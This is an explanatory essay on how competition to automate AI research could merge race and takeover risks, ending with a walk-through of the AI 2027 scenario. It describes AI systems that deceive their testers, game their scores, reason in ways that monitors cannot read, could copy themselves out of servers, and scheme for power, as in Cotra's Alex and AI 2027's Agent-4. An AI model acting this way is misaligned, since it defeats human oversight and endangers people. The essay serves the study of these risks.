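# How a race to automate AI research could lead to an AI takeover

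## Two routes to catastrophe and the point where they meet

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe two pathways to catastrophe. In the race pathway, rival companies or countries cause a catastrophe by cutting back on safety or giving up control because each fears falling behind. In the takeover pathway, AI systems with aims their makers did not intend gain power that people cannot take back. The two call for different remedies, because an agreement between rivals does little to stop an AI system from deceiving its makers, and a company willing to sell a product it already knows is unsafe will hardly be deterred by better testing.

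Some also argue that the two pathways merge when competing developers hand AI research to AI systems. People would then check less of the work just when the systems were improving fastest. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is a well-known version of this argument, though the ideas it combines are older.

### A race without a takeover

Suppose two companies sell software for balancing supply and demand on electricity grids. Engineers at both know from tests that the software mishandles one rare sequence of power-station failures, and that a repair would take six months. Each company expects to lose the national contracts to the other if it delays, so both sell the software as it is. Two winters later, the rare sequence happens during a cold spell, power fails across several countries for weeks, and many thousands of people die. The software fails just as the engineers predicted,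 without having any aims of its own or deceiving anyone.

If both companies had waited, neither would have lost ground to the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem in which every company spends less on safety than it would like and their relative positions stay much the same. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treated such competition as a risk in its own right. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts how likely this competition was to cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. The average answer was 16.6%. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a large enough blackout would qualify even if people remained in control of every machine.

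*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether fear of falling behind makes people less careful, using a game with 338 participants. In each round, two players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised that player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

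Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players facing a 90% ceiling would be more careful than players facing 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. However, for a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, seeing the rival play Unsafe was associated with nearly double the odds of playing Unsafe next. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.113 in the other). Both results are tentative because they come from analyses the researchers ran after their planned ones had failed to support their predictions. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in real life it could hurt others too.

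### A takeover without a race

Now imagine one company with no competitors, which spends fifteen years on a single model and never rushes a test. During training, the model develops an aim that nobody intended, such as keeping as much computing hardware running as possible. It can predict that engineers would retrain it if they discovered this aim, so it answers every test the way they hope. After years of good results, the company lets it run data centres, then payment systems, then power stations. When the model later stops accepting corrections, nobody can switch it off without also shutting down services that people need to live.

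The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of outcome "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

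An AI takeover would not require malice or consciousness. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry mainly about harm as a side effect, such as a very capable system using up resources that people need. They also give the standard reason to expect such a system to seek power, which is that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. This argument about incentives does not establish how strongly any actual model would follow them. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

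### How training can produce the wrong aims

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and no programmer writes its behaviour line by line. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and a computer keeps adjusting the numbers so that the model gets better at, for example, predicting the next word. Developers then use post-training to make the model useful. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some outputs and penalises others, and the computer adjusts the numbers to make rewarded outputs more likely.

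Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers intended. Training can allow this because it scores the model's behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Rendall and colleagues point out that the reasons for a model's behaviour are largely unknown.

Sometimes the score itself is a poor measure of what the developers want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a system's answers and the system learned from the ratings. It got better at convincing the raters that its answers were right, without becoming more accurate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a related term, reward hacking, as behaviour that maximises the score while bypassing or damaging the goal behind it.

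An AI can learn the wrong goal even when its score is sound. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned exactly the same reward during training, so the training scores could not have shown which goal the agent had learned.

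An agent that walks to the wrong corner of a game is harmless, and the researchers found the fault by moving one coin. The worry is about models whose work is so complicated that nobody knows what to change in a test to reveal a similar fault.

### What AI research consists of, and who watches it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and choose which to try. They design experiments, which mostly means writing code and assembling data. They run the experiments, sometimes across thousands of chips that must be monitored for faults. Then they work out what the results mean. AI research automation means AI systems doing this work, which can range from writing code on request to choosing what to study.

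Better AI can come from more computing power or from algorithmic progress, which is improvement through better methods, data and code. For example, a company makes algorithmic progress when it finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that new chips and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost immediately. The resulting loop could be fast enough to cause an "intelligence explosion", by which they mean an acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less. There is a separate mathematical dispute about whether the loop would keep speeding up or fade.

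Most of this happens out of public view. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. Many writers reserve the term for systems that only the developer can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer to count any model that does "privileged" work in the company, such as AI research, making training data or testing other models, even if customers can buy the same model. The wider definition suits the argument about automation because the danger depends on the work the model does and hardly at all on who else has access.

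Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal use as "upstream" of public release because a company's choices about its models this year, which no outsider can examine, shape next year's products. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that internal systems might also run under looser safety rules than public ones, but concedes that this is speculative because outsiders have so little information.

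Oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems do, judge it, and correct or stop it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues insist that it requires both understanding and control. An engineer who must approve every change to the code but can no longer follow the code has no basis for deciding which changes to reject. They also define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even while people work as hard as ever. If a team reads all of the 100 changes its models make each day, and the models then start making 1,000, the team will read only a tenth of them at the same pace.

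### The chain in six links

With these terms in hand, the argument that joins the two pathways runs as follows.

1. Rivals fear falling behind. Each developer, or each government, believes that another may get to much more powerful AI first.
2. They automate AI research, because a company that does so can expect to move faster than one that does not.
3. Progress accelerates, as better models help to build better models.
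4. People check a falling share of the work. The models produce more than anyone can read, and slowing down to read it would give away the lead.
5. Misalignment goes unseen, or people see it and tolerate it because stopping looks more dangerous than carrying on.
6. AI systems gain power that people cannot take back.

Links 1 to 3 are part of the race. Acceleration is an engineering matter, but it intensifies the race because a lead of a few months matters far more when a year's progress takes a month. Links 5 and 6 are part of the takeover pathway, and the unhurried company with its fifteen-year project could reach both without any competitors.

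Link 4 belongs to both routes because the race causes it and it makes a takeover easier. Checking takes time and skilled people, which a developer in a race has least of. A misaligned model is at high risk of exposure when people read its work closely. The work that goes unread is also used to build the next model. Charnock and colleagues list what a misaligned model could do with that work, including skewing safety research, planting weaknesses in code and corrupting the data that trains its successors. A fault in one model could then persist in later ones.

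Link 4 may not hold. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe forces on both sides. Automation may leave fewer human researchers, with less hands-on knowledge of the systems, facing results that are harder to understand. It may also free people to spend more time on checking, and AI systems leave detailed logs and can work under constant monitoring that human employees would not accept. Checking a small share of the work can also be enough, just as factories learn a good deal about their products by testing a sample. But sampling works much less well against a model that can tell which work people will check than it does against random faults.

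The race also affects link 5, because it can make people more willing to tolerate what they have seen. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

### What the chain is worth if a link is weak

Each link can fail while the others hold. Rivals may agree to slow down, or may not be racing at all. Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Automation may go ahead without greatly accelerating research. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that good ideas get harder to find, experiments need scarce computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and long training runs are hard to shorten. Training may turn out well, leaving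 little misalignment to miss. And a misaligned system may never cause a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues hold that this requires the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that offers the opportunity. People decide the last of these when they grant access and permissions.

The percentages are made-up examples, not estimates, and illustrate how the chance of the whole chain holding depends on each link. Each percentage is the chance that a link holds given that all the earlier ones have held.

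| Link | Chance, if the earlier links hold | Chance that the chain gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivals fear falling behind | 90% | 90% |
| 2. They automate AI research | 90% | 81% |
| 3. Progress accelerates | 60% | 49% |
| 4. People check a falling share | 70% | 34% |
| 5. Misalignment goes unseen or tolerated | 40% | 14% |
| 6. AI systems gain irreversible power | 30% | 4% |

Four of the six links are each more likely than not, but the probability of the whole chain is only 4.1%. Making link 1 certain would raise it to just 4.5%, while cutting link 5 from 40% to 10% would lower it to 1%, and doubling link 6 would raise it to 8%. The estimate therefore depends much less on whether companies feel competitive pressure, which few people doubt, than on whether they would notice a misaligned model.

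Multiplying can also give a total that is too low. This happens when someone gives each link a modest probability without assuming that the earlier links have already happened, because earlier links make later ones more likely. For example, people are more likely to stop checking when progress has just sped up. The 4% also covers only this route, so it leaves out the blackout and the fifteen-year deception.

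The table also leaves out how often misalignment would slip through if people kept up with the checking, and the merger of the two pathways depends on that comparison. If the figure were 10% instead of 40%, the fall in oversight would make that step four times as likely, and to that extent the race would contribute to the takeover. But if careful checking would miss a deceptive model just as often as hurried checking does, link 4 would add nothing, and a patient company would be in as much danger as a hurried one.

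## Before 2025: race models and takeover arguments come together

People wrote about AI that builds better AI decades before anyone worried about companies racing to do it. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a capable enough machine could design an even better one, and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the most important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Turing had been gloomier in 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

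In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and then slightly more on one with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Medicine and other fields would then advance enormously from one month to the next, and human researchers "might have to take a back seat". He guessed the date would be 1978.

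The same essay is rather optimistic about the race. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But if America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would confer by satellite and decide to join together. He did not consider what each country's engineers might skip to finish first.

Good gave the process its lasting name, "intelligence explosion", in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. He argued that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also believed that human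 survival depended on building one early.

This added the second and third links in the chain, the automation of AI research and the acceleration that follows. It is an argument that a loop can exist, but it doesn't establish how strong the loop would be, because each machine might design a successor that is only slightly better, with ever greater effort. An editor's note printed with the 1962 essay had already raised a related doubt, that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

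### Why rivals would skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) added the rivalry that Good had left out. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

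Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams race with μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens about half the time, so the team loses about 0.005, which is less than it gains. The same is true for the other team, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

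Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. With n teams, the general result is:

Chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(en), if μ is less than en, and otherwise zero.

For the two teams, that is 50%. Each still wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed completely safe, but the cuts to safety have lowered each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25.

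Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams gamble more. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins. It cuts safety just far enough that the runner-up would have to take more risk than victory is worth in order to overtake it. Its safety level is therefore its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

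| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version. So does a higher μ, because skimping on safety then makes less difference to who wins. Extra teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. A larger field can then be safer, because a weak team that skimps on safety is unlikely to beat all the others. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

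Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams are safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks that it would otherwise lack. The result concerns only knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't bear on whether rivals should be able to inspect each other's safety measures.

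The model leaves out most of the takeover pathway. It represents disaster only as a probability, whether the cause is faulty grid software or a deceptive system that escapes control. Each team's capability is fixed at the start, so no team can use its AI to speed up its own research. Only the winner's AI counts, so a losing team's recklessness never hurts anyone. The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to fall behind, whereas writers on takeover doubt that anyone yet knows how to do that, however far behind they are willing to fall.

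### When holding back pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object instead that Armstrong and colleagues did not explain why the players invest in the race at all. Their study for RAND, an American research organisation, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance, x, of getting AGI first, but x is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, when AGI arrives.

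The result depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra benefit a country can expect from accelerating while the other holds back, is larger than c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the extra benefit is 20.

If c is 10, two cautious countries can each expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 70 and leaves its rival with 30, so both accelerate and end up with 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone can expect only 50, less than the 60 from mutual caution, so caution can last. Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better to accelerate too, because it will lose c anyway and would get 30 by accelerating but only 10 by holding back.

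In this model, the race depends partly on what governments believe about takeover, because c includes the risk of losing control. Persuading both governments that this risk is large could move them from the prisoner's dilemma to a game in which restraint is stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma". If it would be decisive enough to be worth racing for, they argued, a race would also raise the risks of a great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Each side would then have good reason to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways for countries to verify each other's restraint.

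They also modelled a race over many rounds, in which countries benefit from ordinary progress until AGI arrives. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries can choose restraint if steady development benefits them more in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems to get closer. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added risks that build up during the race and found that these could create conditions for cooperation.

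The RAND model's main weakness, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations, is its assumption that both countries agree on the size of the risk. A government that thinks the risk is small can push a worried rival into accelerating. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that the least cautious AI developer may determine the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

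Rendall and colleagues also explain how a race between the United States and China would make loss of control more likely. It would leave less time for alignment, draw people and money away from safety research, and encourage secrecy, which makes public debate and joint safety work harder. They count loss of control as the third danger of an AI race, after the older dangers of being overtaken and starting a war. But they see some hope in this danger, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about technology that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

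### How people might lose control

Race theorists treated disaster as a single number, while other writers tried to describe it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought the usual picture of a malicious machine taking its creators by surprise was probably wrong, and he offered two slower scenarios instead.

In one scenario, AI becomes extremely good at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A police force that uses it to reduce complaints may end up suppressing the complaints and hiding its own failures. People get richer for a while, and it is hard to say when things went wrong. Competition prevents anyone from escaping this. Some countries may slow down, but Christiano expected them to fall behind quickly, economically and militarily.

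His other story is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to score well because doing so gains it more influence. If developers favour systems that seem nice, an influence-seeking system does best by seeming nice. A checker has to understand more than the system does to catch it. Once AI can outthink people, the checkers must be AI systems too, and training may have made them seek influence as well. The systems behave well until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock makes recovery impossible, and then many of them fail together.

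Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems. He noted that it might not, because training changes a system gradually, and the system might acquire roughly the right aims before it was sophisticated enough to earn good scores by seeking influence. He added to the chain a reason to doubt automated checking at link 4 and an account of how misalignment could stay hidden at link 5. He also noted that if progress were fast enough, the same problems would arise inside a single AI lab instead of across the whole economy.

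In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined a disaster driven by competition. Companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and those that hold back fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. One company develops a version that can also do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. The automated companies trade with each other faster than regulators can follow, and in one version of the story, countries with strict rules must loosen them or lose business. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies gradually use up the resources that people need to live.

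A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off. He also gives the example of developers cutting safety because their rivals do, citing work by Armstrong and colleagues. If he is right, correcting or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little unless the competitive pressure also eased, because another company would take its place.

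Critch's story still requires misaligned systems. Competition explains why nobody stops, but people die because the automated companies' real objectives turn out to conflict with human survival. Those objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that nobody can read.

### Cotra's scenario

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) combined the race and the takeover in one argument. Ajeya Cotra argued that a takeover was more likely than not if three assumptions held. First, companies would race to train the most powerful models they could, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity. Second, reinforcement learning on human ratings and other scores across many tasks, already a familiar method, would be enough to produce models that could do advanced research by themselves. Third, companies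 would work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

In her story, a company called Magma uses this method to train a model called Alex. The people who score Alex make systematic mistakes, so it can sometimes earn a higher score by deceiving them than by being honest. Alex understands how its training works and learns to look safe at all times. Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on science and technology, including machine learning research. The copies change the world so quickly that people no longer follow the details and can reward Alex only for whether things seem to be going well. Alex can then do better by seizing control than by continuing to please people. If people catch an early attempt and penalise it, Alex may just learn to be more patient.

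All six links are present in some form, three years before AI 2027. Racing forward is a starting assumption, the copies automate research and speed it up, people lose track of the work, and a misaligned system that passed its tests takes power. But the order is different, because Alex learns to deceive in the laboratory, while Magma's engineers are still in control and before any research has been automated. When people later lose oversight, Alex can act on motives it already has. A patient company that took the same basic precautions would therefore train the same kind of model. The race removes the chance to stop below the dangerous level, or to spend longer finding better precautions.

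Cotra did not claim that all three assumptions were true. She chose racing and weak precautions as a starting point, to ask what would happen without further efforts, and left people's response to warning signs for later work. She did expect someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to try to race ahead, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. She also thought that progress would probably be slower than in the story, with powerful models building on years of experience from earlier ones in public use, which would give people more chances to notice a problem.

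### Putting dates on the argument

Cotra's story has no dates, but Daniel Kokotajlo had already tried writing one with dates in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a post from August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on to 2026. He meant to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or something equally final, but the published part stopped at 2026. The post contributed a method more than a new step in the argument. A writer who has to say what happens each year cannot skip steps, and readers can later compare the story with events. Kokotajlo later co-wrote AI 2027.

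*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave people who fear an AI takeover a reason to join the race. Aschenbrenner expected automated AI research to produce an intelligence explosion and took the danger of misalignment seriously. But he concluded that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He argued that the leader could use part of its lead for extra alignment work during the explosion, and that the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

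The model of Armstrong and colleagues offers some support for this, since when capabilities are public, the leader chooses more safety if its lead is larger. But the model assigns leads at random, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to gain one by competing harder. A rival could respond by doing the same. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, or that an American government would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. Even a well-intentioned leader would have to decide, during an intelligence explosion, how far behind its rivals were and how many weeks of its lead it could give up for safety.

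## April 2025: the AI 2027 scenario step by step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about the decision that Aschenbrenner's plan would leave to whoever leads the race. An American company has a two-month lead over China and some evidence that its best AI system is working against it. A committee must decide whether to use that lead to find out if it is. Most of the story explains how the company got into this position, and there are two endings, one for each way the committee could vote.

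Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, to write the sequel to his 2021 post. He worked out the content with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

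The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021, but this time they continued to an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 war games, in which 8 to 14 players spend four hours acting out the arrival of very capable AI. The games start in April 2027, just after an American company has automated coding and China has stolen the system. The AI Futures Project explains on its *About Us* page that this is the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

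The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and does not recommend anything, according to the foreword to its web edition. Its authors thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but their median dates, by which each thought AGI was as likely as not to exist, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The most likely year can come before the median because the rest of the probability is spread over the decades that follow. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

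In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said he and his coauthors had tried to get the most important points right and then filled in specifics that they knew were individually unlikely. He said they did not choose the most likely event for each month because that would leave out shocking events. If a shocking event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one in three years is about two in three.

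### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier is how many times faster a company makes algorithmic progress with AI help than without it. When the multiplier is 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, so an AI that writes code 100 times faster than a person may produce a multiplier of only 4 or 5.

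The overall pace of progress rises by less than the multiplier. The authors attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. AI researchers can speed up the first half, but new chips still arrive at the normal rate. If the multiplier is m, then:

Overall pace = (m + 1) / 2

A multiplier of 4 therefore gives an overall pace of 2.5 times normal, which the AI Futures Project describes as roughly double. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5 times normal, which the group describes as about five.

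A high multiplier also can't last forever, because it measures speed relative to human researchers, who would eventually run out of discoveries too. Suppose people halve the cost of training a certain model every year, and AI then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost would now halve every 3.65 days. But if people would have reached the limits of the method in five to ten years, the AI would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

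### 2025 and 2026: AI as an assistant

AI 2027 uses a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, and its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. In late 2025, OpenBrain trains Agent-1, a model especially good at AI research, because its leaders expect automating this work to help them beat China and their American competitors.

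In early 2026, the multiplier is 1.5 and people still direct all the research. Agent-1 solves well-defined coding problems very quickly but is bad at long tasks, so people divide the work into small pieces. AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management. Agent-1 reasons in written English, which people can read.

However, nobody can check what Agent-1's training has taught it. OpenBrain's Spec is a document that sets out the goals and rules its models should follow. Agent-1 seems to follow it, except that it often tells researchers what they want to hear. The alignment team, whose job is to give models the intended aims, can't tell whether Agent-1 is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things its trainers can check.

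China joins the race in earnest in mid-2026. It has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI and is about six months behind. Its government starts merging the country's AI research around DeepCent and sends most new chips to a secure site at a nuclear power station.

### January to July 2027: AI takes over the coding

Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027. It designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best people, but its judgement about what to study (its "research taste") only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. People still choose the research direction, and each researcher manages a team of AIs. OpenBrain never finishes training Agent-2 and updates it every day, so safety tests are run on a version that the company is about to replace.

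OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to survive on its own by hacking into servers and installing copies of itself. They don't know whether it would try to. The company decides not to release it and restricts knowledge of its full abilities to a "silo" of 200 company staff and 50 government officials. Of the staff, 140 work on making the models more capable and only 10 work on alignment. The others are 25 in security, monitoring and control, 15 who prepare for dangerous capabilities, and 10 executives.

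China also has spies at OpenBrain, and in February it steals Agent-2's weights, the adjusted numbers that make up the model. The thieves copy about 4% of the file from each of 25 servers and finish in under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, but too late to stop it. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has disconnected its main site from outside networks. OpenBrain's lead is now smaller, and both governments move military forces around Taiwan.

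In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One is a better way for models to learn from their own work. A model spends a long time on a problem, perhaps with many copies working in parallel, and OpenBrain then trains a new version to reach the best answers quickly. The new version can repeat the process on harder problems.

The other breakthrough makes the models' reasoning unreadable. A conventional language model reasons by writing text and reading it back, and each word or word fragment carries only about 17 bits of information. The new model, Agent-3, feeds its internal signals directly back into itself as lists of thousands of numbers, which can carry more than 1,000 times as much information. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". To follow Agent-3's reasoning, researchers must now ask it for a summary or try to decipher the numbers with limited tools.

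This change matters a great deal to the argument about oversight, but it may not happen. As far as the authors knew in April 2025, no leading company had used the technique in its best models. They guessed that it would become worthwhile by April 2027, or that something with a similar effect would replace it. They wrote that if the systems that automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic.

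OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. About four copies do the job of one coder, so together they match 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed. A coding job that used to take a 40-hour week now takes 80 minutes. But the multiplier rises only to 4, because experiments still need time on the chips and people still have to decide which ones are worth running.

By April, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to help with the checking, although Agent-2 is less capable than Agent-3. The alignment team also sets traps, such as telling Agent-3 that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave, but Agent-3 is clever enough to guess that this might be a test. During its honesty training, Agent-3 invents data less and less often, but the team can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

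The multiplier reaches 10 in June, so OpenBrain makes almost a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. Most of its human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. The best still help with planning and research taste, and research would go half as fast without any people. But they spend most of their time trying to keep up with the AIs, which produce another week's worth of results every night. When a researcher suggests an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

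Outsiders know even less. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the institute does not see Agent-3. New security rules also push out some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they might leak information. In July, OpenBrain releases a smaller model called Agent-3-mini and announces that it has achieved AGI.

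### August to October 2027: the case against Agent-4

By August, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25 and DeepCent has one of 10. China is two months behind and has half as much computing power as OpenBrain, so it expects to fall further behind. It approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, but they are not interested.

Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Algorithmic progress is also about 50 times faster than its ordinary pace, or roughly a year of progress every week. At that rate, a two-month lead equals eight or nine years of ordinary research.

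People can barely follow Agent-4's work. Copies of Agent-3 read every line of code and report anything suspicious, but they can't understand Agent-4's internal signals, just as people can't understand Agent-3's. Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so the company depends on it for protection against Chinese hackers while trying to find out whether it is trustworthy.

AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned. Agent-3 tries to look good to OpenBrain but does not plot against it. Agent-4 understands that its aims differ from the company's and is willing to scheme to achieve them. Its training has mainly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and has rewarded honesty only where someone could check. As a result, it roughly wants to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid losing power, and it cares very little about what people want.

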